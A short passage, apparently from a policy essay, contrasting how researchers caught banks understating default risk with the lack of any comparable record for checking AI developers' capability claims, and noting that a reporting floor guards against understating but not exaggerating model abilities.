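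Researchers could catch the banks understating risk because thousands of borrowers default every year, and anyone with the data can compare forecasts with results. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted catastrophes. The banks also had a simple incentive to report low risk, while developers' incentives are mixed, since a model that is very good at hacking is dangerous but also attractive to security companies. A floor would guard against developers understating their models' abilities, but not against developers exaggerating them.
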